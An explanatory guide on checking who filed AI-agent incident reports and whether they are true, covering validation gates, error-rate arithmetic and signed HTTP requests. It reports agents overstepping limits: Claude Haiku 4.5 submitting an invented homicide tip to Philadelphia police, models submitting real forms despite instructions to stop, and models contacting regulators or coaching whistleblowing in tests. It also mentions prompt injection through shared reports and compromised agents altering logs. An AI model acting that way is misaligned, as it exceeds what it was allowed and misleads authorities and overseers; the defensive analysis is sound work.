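# Verifying who filed an AI agent's incident report: identity checks and basic validation gates

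## What agent-filed reports are and what needs checking

An agent-filed report is an incident report that an AI agent wrote and submitted, with or without a person's approval. It may describe the agent's own mistake, the behaviour of another company's software or a suspected crime. These reports can reach registries of AI failures, corporate security teams and public bodies, often through a web form or programming interface that checks very little. Verifying a report means finding out who sent it and whether its contents are true.

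The Philadelphia Police Department received a report of this kind at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, filled in the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders, a website where the department collects public tips about unsolved killings. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and continued "I recall seeing someone matching the description", placing this person near a street named on the page. The message ended by asking the police to get in touch, but Claude had left the optional name and contact fields blank, and the page described no suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* pointed out.

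Claude contacted the police without being told to. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. From the transcript, Anthropic concluded that Claude seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis could change its view. An investigator reading the tip would have had no way to tell whether it was example content.

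The tip went to the site's spam and never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center for review. Officials did not explain why, so the episode is poor evidence that the site can recognise an agent. As a second check, people vet every tip before any investigator follows it up, the department said in a statement that appears in Engadget's *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*. The department also said that a tip is "a lead to assess" whoever sends it.

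Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to the police timeline in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The company ended the automated test, added a validation step for later tests, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* reports that the department found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic notified it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

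Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four categories of unintended behaviour, and rates the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. That rating seems fair for the Philadelphia case, because no investigator followed the false lead. But this depended on a spam label that nobody has explained, and the truth about who sent the report came from the sender's own disclosure.

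### Agents, models and operators

An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser or a database connection. The same model can run inside many agents belonging to different customers. The operator is the person or organisation that runs a particular agent and is accountable for it. The Philadelphia case was simpler than most because Anthropic both made the model and operated the agent. If a hotel chain's agent, running on Claude, had sent the same tip, the hotel chain would have been the operator, and the police would have gained little from knowing that the text came from Claude.

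A person can be responsible for a report without having approved it, and an operator can sincerely but wrongly believe that an agent submits nothing without a person's approval. Search Engine Journal describes two more of the cases that Anthropic disclosed. In one, an unreleased research model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. In a separate evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

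An intake channel is the form, address or programming interface through which reports arrive. A gate is a check, such as Philadelphia's human review, that a report must pass before it goes further.

### Whom the report is about

Some agents report their own failures. One advantage of these reports is that the agent, or at least its operator, usually has the records of what the agent did. People also tend to believe admissions that hurt the speaker, so a forger can send a false confession in a competitor's name.

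Evidence is harder to get when an agent reports another agent. The reporting agent sees only its own side of the exchange, and the company it accuses often holds the logs that would settle the matter. That company has reason to dispute the report and may be the only party able to disprove it.

False reports about a person or a firm have the gravest consequences, since they can trigger an investigation of someone who did nothing wrong. The Philadelphia tip was one such report, and Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* described it as reportedly the first known case of an agent giving a false tip to the authorities. Anthropic's testers had seen related behaviour a year earlier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* recounts an experiment in which they placed the model in a fictional pharmaceutical company, where it found evidence of manipulated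 clinical trials. Given vague instructions, it wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a newsroom, with detailed documentation. If those messages had reached real inboxes, they would have been faithful to every document the model had read but still false, because the firm and its trials did not exist. A check on the sender's honesty would miss this kind of failure.

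The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a later simulation in which Claude raised concerns with a company's leadership, was refused, and then coached an employee in whistleblowing methods. If that employee had then filed a complaint herself, a model would have shaped its content, but it would not count as agent-filed because a person submitted it. Reports from people and agents can therefore be hard to tell apart, and a channel that wants to treat them differently has to decide how to separate them.

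Suppose firm A and its supplier B share a database, and each runs an agent with access to it. A registry of AI incidents receives a report, in the name of firm A's agent, that supplier B's agent deleted 412 rows from the database at 14:02 UTC on 3 November 2026. The report is specific and plausible, but anyone could have typed it.

### Four separate questions

The registry needs to ask who holds the key used to send this report, who is responsible for it, whether a language model took part (and if so, which one), and whether the report is true.

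The key is a secret number that a sender uses to sign a message. The recipient checks the signature against a key it already has on file. This check is the usual form of authentication, which means confirming that a sender controls the identity it claims. An operator stands behind a report by accepting responsibility for it. The registry cares most about whether the report's central claim is true, here that B's agent deleted those rows at that time. A report is valid if its central claim proves true and it falls within the channel's scope. If B's agent deleted the rows under a clean-up rule that A had agreed to, the claim is true, but the registry may still decide that no incident took place.

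A good answer to one question does not settle the others. People may rely too much on a valid signature in particular, because a computer can check one instantly. The table lists five ways the same report could have come about.

| What lies behind the report | A's key signed it | A stands behind it | A language model wrote it | The claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's agent recorded the deletion, and a manager at A approved the report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
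| A's agent misread a log, and the manager approved the report anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thief with A's stolen key typed up a deletion that never happened | Yes | No | No | No |
| An engineer at A saw the deletion and, with A's backing, filled in the web form by hand, without the key | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A former employee's own agent sent an accurate account in A's name | No | No | Yes | Yes |

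Among the rows with a yes in any one column, each of the other columns contains both a yes and a no. Confirming one fact therefore doesn't settle any of the other three, although it can make another more likely. A firm that signs its reports and puts its name to them has something to lose by sending false ones. That is a reason to read its reports sooner, but the registry still needs to look at the database.

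Knowing which model wrote a report can help with diagnosis, for instance if one model turns out to produce false sightings whenever a text box is empty. It does little to identify the sender, since A, B and the former employee could all be using the same model.

The Philadelphia police began with almost no information on any of the four questions. The tip carried no name, and its phrasing implied a human witness. By October they knew that Anthropic had run the agent and that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the tip, which fully answered the questions about the operator and the model. The tip was still false. The only clue the police had had since July pointed to that, because their own page contained no description of a suspect.

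### Channels open to agents

Any public form that accepts anonymous text can receive an agent-filed report, even if its owner doesn't want one. A few channels deal specifically with AI failures, including FLARE-AI and the Agent Incident Registry. Two small ones, CoreyAI and AgentRisk, openly invite agents to file reports. The information below comes from their own descriptions in May 2026, and anyone planning to rely on either should first confirm that it still runs.

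CoreyAI's *The CVE for AI* is named after the security industry's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It promises a reporting protocol in which "bots are witnesses". People or bots could submit incidents through a programming interface, a web form, email, Discord or Telegram, with a free allowance of 100 reports a day. A monthly contest offered cash prizes of A$300, A$150 and A$50 for the incidents with the most impact, and bots competed on equal terms with people. The site's count of four "bot witnesses" included an empty slot for the reader's own bot and a bot that filed reports on behalf of human witnesses, based on what they told it over Telegram.

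CoreyAI offered less detail on checking reports. It said that the "community verifies" and scores incidents, without explaining who belongs to the community or what evidence would satisfy it. It also matched reports to two public lists of AI weaknesses and attack techniques, the OWASP LLM Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, but this only sorts reports by type, and an invented incident can be sorted just as well. The fields it listed for a report were title, severity, category, description and evidence, with none for the operator. Reading the database required no key. Filing may have required one, but the sample code supplied only a bot name chosen by the sender. The same sample reported a different model, GPT-4, for making up the price of a crypto token.

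CoreyAI also awarded a "Verified Contributor" badge for every five submissions. A sender using the full daily allowance would have earned twenty on the first day. The badge measured activity and did not show that anyone had checked the contributor's identity. Together, the badges and cash for the most striking incidents rewarded volume and drama, with little proof required of who the sender was or whether the event had happened.

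AgentRisk's *The Definitive Resource for Agent Risk* required slightly more identification. Agents or their builders submitted incidents as structured files through a pull request, a proposed change to a shared project's files on the code-hosting service GitHub. This requires a GitHub account, so each submission has at least a pseudonym attached. AgentRisk's own agents would then review it for accuracy, structure and "genuine incident value", with "no human bottleneck", and AgentRisk would pay contributors a bounty for reports that passed, in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The project appeared not to have launched yet, since it displayed two sample incidents and promised bounties "at launch".

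A reviewing agent can judge a report's structure from the file alone, but not its accuracy. To confirm that B's agent deleted 412 rows, the reviewer would need the database's log or B's cooperation, and AgentRisk described no way of getting either. Better documentation would earn a larger bounty, but a language model can document an invented event as fluently as a real one.

One of AgentRisk's two samples concerns an unsecured database that let an intruder take over any agent on a platform called Moltbook. An intruder who then filed a report would be sending it from the victim's own agent, possibly with the victim's credentials.

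The other risk in AgentRisk's design arises after a report is accepted. Its sample code inserted the collected incidents into an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. Other agents would therefore receive a false report as advice. A malicious report could carry a prompt injection, which is text planted in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Under AgentRisk's plan, no person would review the report before it reached other agents.

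## Deciding how strict the checks should be

AgentRisk planned to pass accepted reports straight to other agents, while the Philadelphia police treat a tip as a lead for a person to assess. AgentRisk needed stricter checks because a false report could do more damage there. How strict the checks should be also depends on who might send false reports and why.

### How a report can go wrong

Five things could go wrong with the report about firm A's database, and no single gate would catch them all.

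A's agent might make an honest mistake, such as misreading a time zone or blaming B's agent for a deletion that A's own software made. The signature would be genuine and A would stand behind the report, so only a comparison with the database would expose the error. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to compile 253 incident records from public reports and check each one against the most detailed source they could open. The sources confirmed 168 records as written and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two records conflicted with their sources and seven remained unconfirmed. Someone had already thought these incidents worth publishing, so an open web form would probably attract more invented reports. But if the team had rejected every record with a wrong detail, it would have lost 76 of the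 244 incidents it verified. A registry that finds 421 missing rows where the report says 412 should correct the report and keep it.

An attacker might have hijacked A's agent, for instance with a prompt injection in a file that the agent reads. Authentication would not detect this, because the real agent signs the report with the real key. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, that a compromised agent may also alter its own logs to hide what happened. The registry therefore needs corroborating evidence that the sender does not control, such as a record from the company that hosts the database. Calling a person at A, on a number the registry already had, would also expose many hijackings. Attackers can also hijack a model that the registry uses to screen reports.

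Authentication is the right gate for stopping an outsider who types A's name into the form. This is probably the easiest of the five problems to stop, provided that the registry has the correct public key for A and nobody has stolen the matching private key.

A might also be B's rival and file a false accusation under its own name. The report would easily pass authentication. The registry can hold A to account afterwards because it knows who filed the report, but it can stop the accusation beforehand only by seeking corroboration and hearing B's side. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a subtler abuse, in which someone files crafted reports and combines them with a channel's published totals to work out confidential details of a competitor's incident. A registry that publishes totals should avoid categories so small that readers can infer details of one firm's incident.

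Finally, someone might flood the queue. Each report can look plausible, so the registry needs to limit how many reports one sender may file and stop that sender from returning under new names. Floods can also happen without a coordinated attack. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open source products, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The pause, due to last until the end of the year, also shut out people with valid reports.

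### What a report sets in motion

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. They distinguished four things a recipient can do with a report: share the information, disclose it publicly, start an audit or take regulatory action. They found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold firms accountable, because the two goals often call for opposite designs.

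NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System to learn from incidents. It removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Its reporters are people, not agents, but in any channel where a report can rarely lead to punishment, a false one does limited harm, so the channel can accept reports it cannot prove.

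A registry of AI incidents may want to use the same report for several purposes. The table lists a suggested minimum level of proof for each, with the deletion at firm A as the example.

| What the report triggers | Damage if the report is false | Suggested minimum before acting |
|---|---|---|
| One more count in a statistic | A slightly wrong total | Complete fields, duplicates merged, and a separate count for unverified reports |
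| A private alert to A and B | An hour or so of staff time at each firm | A named database and time that B can look up, and a label saying that nobody has verified the claim |
| A public accusation against B | Lost customers and perhaps a lawsuit | A's signature, a responsible person at A, corroboration from outside A, and a chance for B to reply |
| An automatic shutdown of B's agent | An outage for B's customers | A record of the deletion directly from the database host, and a shutdown that covers only this database and expires unless a person renews it |

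The method in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) combines multiple reports of one event into a single record, so fifty complaints about the deletion would count once. This keeps repeated reports from inflating a statistic, but it would still count fifty invented deletions at fifty firms as separate incidents.

A private alert needs little proof because B can check its own logs, and a delay could allow more damage if B's agent is still deleting rows. An automatic shutdown is also urgent, but it needs more proof because it takes effect before anyone reads the report. If a web form alone could trigger a shutdown, any competitor could take B offline by submitting a false report.

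Milder automatic penalties carry the same risk. ClawHub is a marketplace for agent add-ons. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that any signed-in user can report a listing there, and it includes holds and hidden listings among the ways to protect users. Signing in seems to be enough proof of identity when a moderator will read the complaint. But if a fixed number of complaints hid a listing automatically, a seller with that many accounts could get a rival's product hidden.

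Other organisations may also react more drastically than the channel's operators intended. In late July 2026 a new GitHub account published dozens of supposed vulnerabilities, many of them in the database software SQLite, and some received entries in the public CVE catalogue. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, written for the security company JFrog, Berger (2026) examined 55 of the account's advisories and found that 54 were fabricated. By then the US National Vulnerability Database had rated several as critical, and the software company Red Hat had given one the maximum score of 10, which it lowered to 7.6 a day later. MITRE, which takes submissions to the catalogue through a public form, did no real identity check, and nobody later in the process had to reproduce the reported flaws.

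Light checks may be inadequate because some companies automatically open urgent repair jobs for any catalogue entry rated critical. Berger warns that an AI agent assigned to such a job could try to patch code that does not exist. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis, according to Coopersmith's (2026) post to a security mailing list, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*. Some entries had already been public for days. If the rejection covered all 55, it also removed the one advisory that described a real bug.

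The registry could avoid this by making its checks strict enough for the most drastic step that its recipients automate. It usually can't know what that step is, so it is more practical to attach a machine-readable verification status to each entry. Recipients could then set their systems to ignore unverified entries.

### Lost true reports and accepted false ones

Bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting security flaws, have long treated dismissing a true report as a worse error than accepting a false one. Ellis, who helped build the review queues at the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, explains the reasoning in *Needle problem?* (2026). Accepting a false report wastes an hour, while dismissing a true one leaves the flaw in place and teaches the researcher that reporting is not worth the effort. The next person to find the flaw may then not report it at all. Ellis still thinks the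 principle is right, but says it fails when people can generate plausible false reports in bulk, because each one takes an hour of a skilled person's time.

How strict the checks on an incident report should be depends on what the registry is about to do with it. Let p be the chance that the report is valid, L the harm from ignoring a valid report, and C the harm from acting on an invalid one. The expected harm is pL from ignoring the report and (1−p)C from acting on it, so acting is better when p is greater than C/(C+L).

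One pass mark for every purpose works badly because the harm from a mistake depends on what the registry does with the report. Suppose missing a real deletion would do 19 times as much harm as sending B a false private alert. The registry should then send the alert whenever the report has more than a 5% chance of being valid. A false public accusation, however, might do 19 times as much harm as withholding a true one, which would raise the threshold to 95%. These ratios are illustrative, and a real registry would have to estimate its own.

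A gate strict enough to stop every false report can also reject many true ones. Wang and colleagues tested their own review process on 26 simulations of past incidents, 8 of which contained a serious fault. The reviewing model and automated checks rejected all 8 faulty simulations but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. The simulations were software, so these percentages do not apply to incident reports. Rejection also did less harm there, because the builder received the complaints and could repair a simulation up to three times. An operator whose true report is rejected may not try again. The registry can lose fewer true reports by saying which information is missing and inviting a corrected version.

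Ellis objects more generally to strict checks at submission. Ellis thinks limits on AI-assisted submissions or on researchers with a low reputation can help for a while, but a vulnerability exists no matter who found it. An incident registry that refused all unsigned reports would have the same problem, because it would turn away the engineer at A who saw the deletion and filled in the form by hand.

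Quarantine avoids this problem by holding a report unverified, neither counted nor discarded, until more evidence arrives. The engineer's report could trigger a private alert on the first day while any public accusation waited. Wei and Heim suggest a similar arrangement for serious incidents, where a firm files a short notice soon after discovery and adds details as it investigates. Quarantine needs a time limit and someone responsible for it, or reports will be held indefinitely and in effect discarded.

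### The share of passing reports that are valid

To use a threshold such as 5% or 95%, the registry has to know how much it can trust a report that has passed its gate. This depends on both the gate and the reports people send.

Let π be the share of arriving reports that are valid, s the share of valid reports that pass, and f the false pass rate, which is the share of invalid reports that get through. If N reports arrive, πN of them are valid and πsN of those pass. The remaining (1−π)N are invalid, and (1−π)fN of those pass. Dividing the valid reports that pass by all the reports that pass, N cancels out:

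valid share after the gate = πs / (πs + (1−π)f)

Suppose a gate passes 95% of valid reports and 20% of invalid ones. If 160 of 1,000 arriving reports are valid, the gate passes 152 valid and 168 invalid reports, so about 48% of what passes is valid. If only 40 of the 1,000 are valid, the same gate passes 38 valid and 192 invalid reports, and the share drops to about 17%. The share of valid reports changed by a similar amount at curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. About 5% of its security reports were genuine in early July 2025, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), and 15–16% were by April 2026, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

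The next table keeps s at 0.95 and varies the false pass rate. All its figures are illustrative.

| Valid share on arrival | Valid share after the gate, f = 0.20 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 48% | 78% | 95% |
| 4% | 17% | 44% | 80% |

When most arriving reports are invalid, lowering f helps far more than raising s. Passing every valid report instead of 95% of them would raise the 17% chance by less than one percentage point. That chance is already well above the 5% threshold for a private alert. But to reach the 95% threshold for a public accusation when 4% of arriving reports are valid, the gate could pass only about one in 480 invalid reports. A check on a form's fields is unlikely to come close to that.

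Adding a second gate helps if the two fail for different reasons. Two independent gates that each pass 20% of invalid reports would together pass 4%. But a fluent, complete forgery may satisfy both a field check and a reader who judges plausibility, and then the second gate adds little. Checking the signature and the database host's log works better, because a forger would need both A's key and a false entry in someone else's records. Each extra gate also loses some valid reports, so s falls.

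### The cost in reviewers' time

Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 forged reports to the same illustrative gate. With f at 0.20, 2,000 of them reach a person. If each takes 30 minutes to disprove, reviewing them all takes 1,000 hours, or 25 people working full time for a week. A team with 100 hours a week to spare would need ten weeks, and any genuine reports in the queue would be delayed too.

Thirty minutes per report is a low assumption. According to *Death by a thousand slops*, a post from curl's lead developer, each security report occupied three or four people for perhaps 30 minutes each, and sometimes up to three hours. At 30 minutes each, that is one and a half to two hours of work per report, which would raise the 1,000 hours to between 3,000 and 4,000.

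Microsoft has a real queue of about this size. Ellis cites a conference talk in which Joe Miller said that submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month and that an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem did not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%. On those figures, Microsoft still spends at least 2,400 hours a month on such reports, about the working time of 15 engineers. Before the tenfold rise, even a 42% share would have taken only about 420 hours a month.

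The average review time per report may also rise as the gate improves. Reviewers can close obvious junk quickly, so a gate that removes only the junk leaves them with the slower cases. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says assessing an issue at curl now takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. A registry that has halved the number of false reports reaching its staff should therefore check whether the time they spend on review has also halved.

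### Why a gate gets weaker

A false pass rate measured in March may be badly out of date by June, because senders learn what the gate checks. Suppose the registry rejects any deletion report without a database transaction number. At first only 20% of forgers think to include one, so f is 0.20. Once they learn the rule, 90% make up a number in the right format. If 4% of arriving reports are valid, the valid share after the gate falls from 17% to just over 4%, so the gate barely raises it. When f equals s, the valid share after the gate is the same as on arrival.

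Agents make this kind of learning easier because a forger's agent can submit dozens of variations, compare the rejections and keep the version that passes. Detailed rejection messages speed this up, but honest senders need them to repair their reports. The registry could explain missing fields in full while revealing little about how it compares a report with outside records.

Keeping a gate's rule secret only works for a while. A gate lasts longer if a sender can know exactly how it works and still be unable to pass without genuine evidence. For example, a made-up transaction number fails when the registry looks it up in records that the database host controls. Nobody is trying to get honest mistakes past the gate, so if f rises for forgeries but not for mistakes, someone has probably worked out the rule.

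Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack that never shows up in a report. No check on incoming reports can catch such an attack, because there is no report of it to check.

### Measuring a gate

To estimate s and f, the registry can plant test reports that it already knows to be true or false. It could set up a small database, have one agent delete 412 rows and another report the deletion, then write a matching report about a copy of the database where nothing happened. Because the reports match, the gate cannot tell true from false by writing style alone. Wang and colleagues use a similar pairing in their simulations, where the control version lacks only the supposed cause of the harm.

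The planted reports should arrive through the ordinary form, and the reviewers should not know which ones they are. The registry must also keep them from triggering alerts or being counted in statistics. If 40 of 200 planted false reports pass, the estimate of f is 0.20, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.26. Small tests give much less precise estimates. Wang and colleagues' reviewers caught all 8 faulty simulations, but a gate that misses 31% of faults would still catch all 8 about one time in twenty.

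Planted reports test the checks only against forgeries that the registry's staff thought of. The registry also needs to thoroughly investigate a random sample of the reports it rejected, to find out which true reports it is wrongly rejecting.

Suppose auditors examine 300 rejected reports and find no valid ones. If the true share of valid reports among the rejections were v, the chance of this result would be (1−v)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives v = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound, because if the true share were any higher, an audit of this size would find no valid reports less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same bound. Wang and colleagues use a more cautious formula, the Wilson bound, for simulations that never caused harm, and it would give about 1.3% here.

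The 1% is a share of the rejections, not of the true reports. With 10,000 arrivals, of which 400 are valid, the illustrative gate passes 380 valid and 1,920 invalid reports and rejects 7,700. If 1% of the rejections were valid, the registry would have kept 380 true reports and lost 77, or about one in six of the true reports. The audit result is therefore compatible with an s of either 0.95 or 0.83.

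At 30 minutes a report, auditing 300 rejections takes 150 hours. A sample of 60 takes 30 hours and gives an upper bound of about 5%. The auditors should separately record reports they can neither confirm nor disprove, as Wang and colleagues did with their seven unconfirmed records. If six of the 300 stay unresolved, as many as 2% of the sample could be valid, and the 1% upper bound for a sample of that size no longer holds.

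The registry should repeat the audit when the mix of incoming reports changes, and sample the most serious claims separately. A random sample of 300 reports might include only two or three about an agent that is still deleting data, which is too few to show whether the gate is blocking such reports.

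## Confirming that the sender holds a registered key

A registry can confirm who sent a report in several ways. The weaker methods require the sender to reveal a secret, which anyone who sees it can copy. The sender can instead use a stronger method to prove that it holds a secret key without sending the key.

### From a typed name to a signed report

A typed name doesn't prove who sent a report, and CoreyAI's sample code supplied only a name. The User-Agent header, a line in which a web client describes itself, is no better because any client can send any text. A network address is harder to fake but often ambiguous. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, point out that a cloud platform owns its addresses and that little ties an address to the customer renting the server.

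An interface key, or API key, is a long random string that the registry issues to A and that A's agent attaches to every report. It proves only that the sender knows the string. A thief who finds the key in source code, a request log or a configuration file can file reports as A until somebody cancels it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes these keys as a primary target of state-sponsored theft because they give lasting and often broad access.

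Many firms also give one key to several agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% of organisations running agents on shared keys. If A does this, the registry cannot tell which agent filed the report, or block a faulty agent without blocking the others. An interface key is also weak evidence in a dispute, because the registry receives the key with every submission and B could argue that someone there wrote the report.

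An access token is also a string that the sender attaches, but a login service issues it for a limited time and purpose. A token that lasts an hour and permits only filing is far less useful to a thief than a permanent key that also opens confidential entries. However, anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires.

Mutual TLS replaces the copyable string with a private key that stays with A. TLS is the encryption behind "https" addresses, and normally only the website proves its identity. In the mutual version, A's agent also presents a certificate and signs part of the exchange that opens the connection with the private key. A thief who breaks into the registry therefore finds nothing to reuse and has to steal the key from A.

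Mutual TLS identifies only whoever opened the connection and leaves no proof in the report. If the registry receives its traffic through a proxy run by a company such as Cloudflare, as many websites do, the agent's connection ends at the proxy, and the registry has to rely on the proxy to pass on who connected. Cloudflare proposed both signed requests and a form of mutual TLS for bots in May 2025, and signed requests have been adopted far more widely, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*.

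A private key can also sit on a server for years, where thieves have time to find it. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, uses short-lived certificates instead. Before issuing one, a service at A checks details of the requesting program, for instance which machine and cloud account it runs on. The registry then learns that the report came from a program that passed A's check, and a stolen certificate soon expires. An intruder who can run code inside that program can still request new certificates. The registry would also have to trust A's issuing service, which is more practical with a few large partners than on a public form.

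Signing a web request puts the proof in the message itself. A signs the report with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, even years later or after the message has passed through a proxy. The registry can also show the signed report to B as evidence, since nobody at the registry could have produced the signature. A forger has to steal the private key, get A's software to sign something false, or reuse a message that A signed. Careful design of the signed message can prevent reuse.

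### One signed submission, step by step

Suppose A's agent files the deletion report at 14:10 UTC, eight minutes after the deletion, and the registry already has A's public key. The method follows HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), which the IETF, the internet standards body, published in February 2024.

A's software first computes a hash of the report, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then assembles this text:

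```
"@method": POST
"@authority": registry.example
"@path": /reports
"content-digest": sha-256=:(hash of the report):
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest")
  ;created=1793715000;expires=1793715060
  ;keyid="firm-a-reports-1";nonce="(random value)"
```

POST means the request submits something, and the next two lines give its destination. The two times count seconds from the start of 1970, so this signature was created at 14:10:00 and is valid for one minute. The nonce is a random value that A uses only once. A's software signs the whole text with the private key and sends the signature with the report. The times and the nonce are part of the signed text, so nobody can extend the expiry time without invalidating the signature.

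The registry then makes these checks:

1. It looks up the key and confirms that it belongs to A, the sender named in the report.
2. It confirms that A signed every part on the registry's own list of required parts, and that the signature is neither expired nor dated in the future, allowing a few seconds for clocks that disagree.
3. It rebuilds the text from the request it received and verifies the signature with A's public key.
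4. It hashes the report it received and compares the result with the signed hash.
5. It looks for the nonce in its list of those A has already used, rejects the message if it is there, and otherwise adds it.

The registry checks the nonce last so that a stranger without A's key cannot fill the list of used nonces with junk. It must look up and add the nonce in one operation, or two copies of the same message that arrive together could both pass. To keep the list short, the registry can delete a nonce once the signature carrying it has expired and the few seconds of allowance have passed.

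If every check passes, someone holding A's key signed exactly this report for this address within about the last minute, and the registry has not accepted the same message before.

Most of the attacks in the next table start with a copy of a message that A signed. TLS encrypts messages in transit, but a copy could leak from a proxy, a debugging log or another recipient.

| What the registry or A leaves out | Attack that then works |
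|---|---|
| The hash of the report | The attacker keeps A's signature and rewrites the report to accuse supplier C |
| Comparing the signed hash with the report received | The same rewriting works, because the old hash still matches the signature |
| The website in the destination | A reports the deletion privately to B, and someone at B submits it to the public registry as A's filing |
| The path in the destination | The attacker takes a drill that A sent to the registry's practice address and submits it as a real incident |
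| The method | The attacker turns A's signed request to view a report into a request to delete it |
| The times | The attacker resubmits the report in March 2027, after the registry has cleared its list of used nonces |
| The nonce | The attacker submits the same report 500 times before it expires |
| Confirming that the key belongs to A | The attacker signs with a key registered to someone else and types A's name |
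| Verifying the signature | Any text in the signature field passes |

The last failure is easy to overlook because a registry that has switched verification off still accepts every valid signature. The IETF therefore advises testing with invalid signatures too. The registry can include reports with invalid signatures among the planted reports it uses to measure its gates.

The registry should also record which signing algorithm goes with each key, and not let the sender choose. The IETF describes an attack on software that lets the sender choose. The attacker switches to an algorithm based on a shared secret and uses A's public key as that secret. Since everyone knows the public key, anyone could then sign as A.

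These checks will reject some legitimate reports. A report that waits two minutes in A's outgoing queue arrives expired, and a proxy that rewrites the path breaks the signature. The registry should return an error naming the failed check and accept a freshly signed copy. If a connection drops after the registry has accepted a report, A's agent may sign and send it again with a new nonce, and the replay check will accept it as new. A report number inside the signed text lets the registry detect the duplicate.

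Meunier and Major suggest separating signatures that fail a check from those the recipient cannot check, for instance because it cannot obtain the public key. An incident registry could reject reports whose signatures fail, with an explanation, and quarantine those whose signatures it cannot check. It should also quarantine unsigned reports, since a missing signature is not evidence of dishonesty.

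### Web Bot Auth and the state of the standards

RFC 9421 is a Proposed Standard, the first formal level of IETF standard. Each application that uses it must specify which parts of a message to sign and how recipients find the public keys. Web Bot Auth, the IETF's project for bots that visit websites, specifies both. An operator publishes its public keys at a web address, normally a fixed one on its own domain, and its agent includes that address in every request. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature, so it can recognise a returning agent without registering it in advance.

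The scheme was still unfinished in September 2026. The IETF's working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September, and the draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless revised. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, had set April 2026 as the date for sending the technical specifications to the IETF's steering group. The charter limits the work to websites meant for people and excludes programming interfaces. The scheme would therefore cover an agent that fills in the registry's web form, but not one that submits through the registry's programming interface. For that interface, the registry can use RFC 9421 directly, as in the example above, but it has to publish its own signing rules.

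Web Bot Auth's minimum requirements are too weak for incident reports. An agent complies if it signs only the destination website and the address of its keys. Anyone who copies the signature can attach it to a different report on the same website until it expires, which Meunier and Major recommend should take no more than 24 hours. They make signing a hash of the message body optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and hashing would force agents to hold a whole message in memory before sending it. An incident registry should require the hash because the body contains the accusation.

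In practice, a signature may not cover the whole request. In an example from August 2025, reproduced in Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, OpenAI signed a request from Operator, its agent that used a web browser. The signature was valid for an hour and covered the method, the website, the path and the address of OpenAI's keys, but not the body. If Operator had filed an incident report that way, anyone with a copy could have rewritten the report within the hour and the signature would still have been valid.

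A registry that uses Cloudflare to verify signatures still needs its own nonce list. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation, updated on 27 August 2026, recommends including a nonce but states that Cloudflare does not check it. Cloudflare relies on short expiry times and suggests that a minute is often enough. It also accepts only one signing algorithm, Ed25519, and only an older format for the address of the keys. It rejects the newer format required by Meunier and Major's September draft, so an agent that follows the draft exactly would fail Cloudflare's check. Until Cloudflare and the draft agree, the registry should tell senders which version it accepts.

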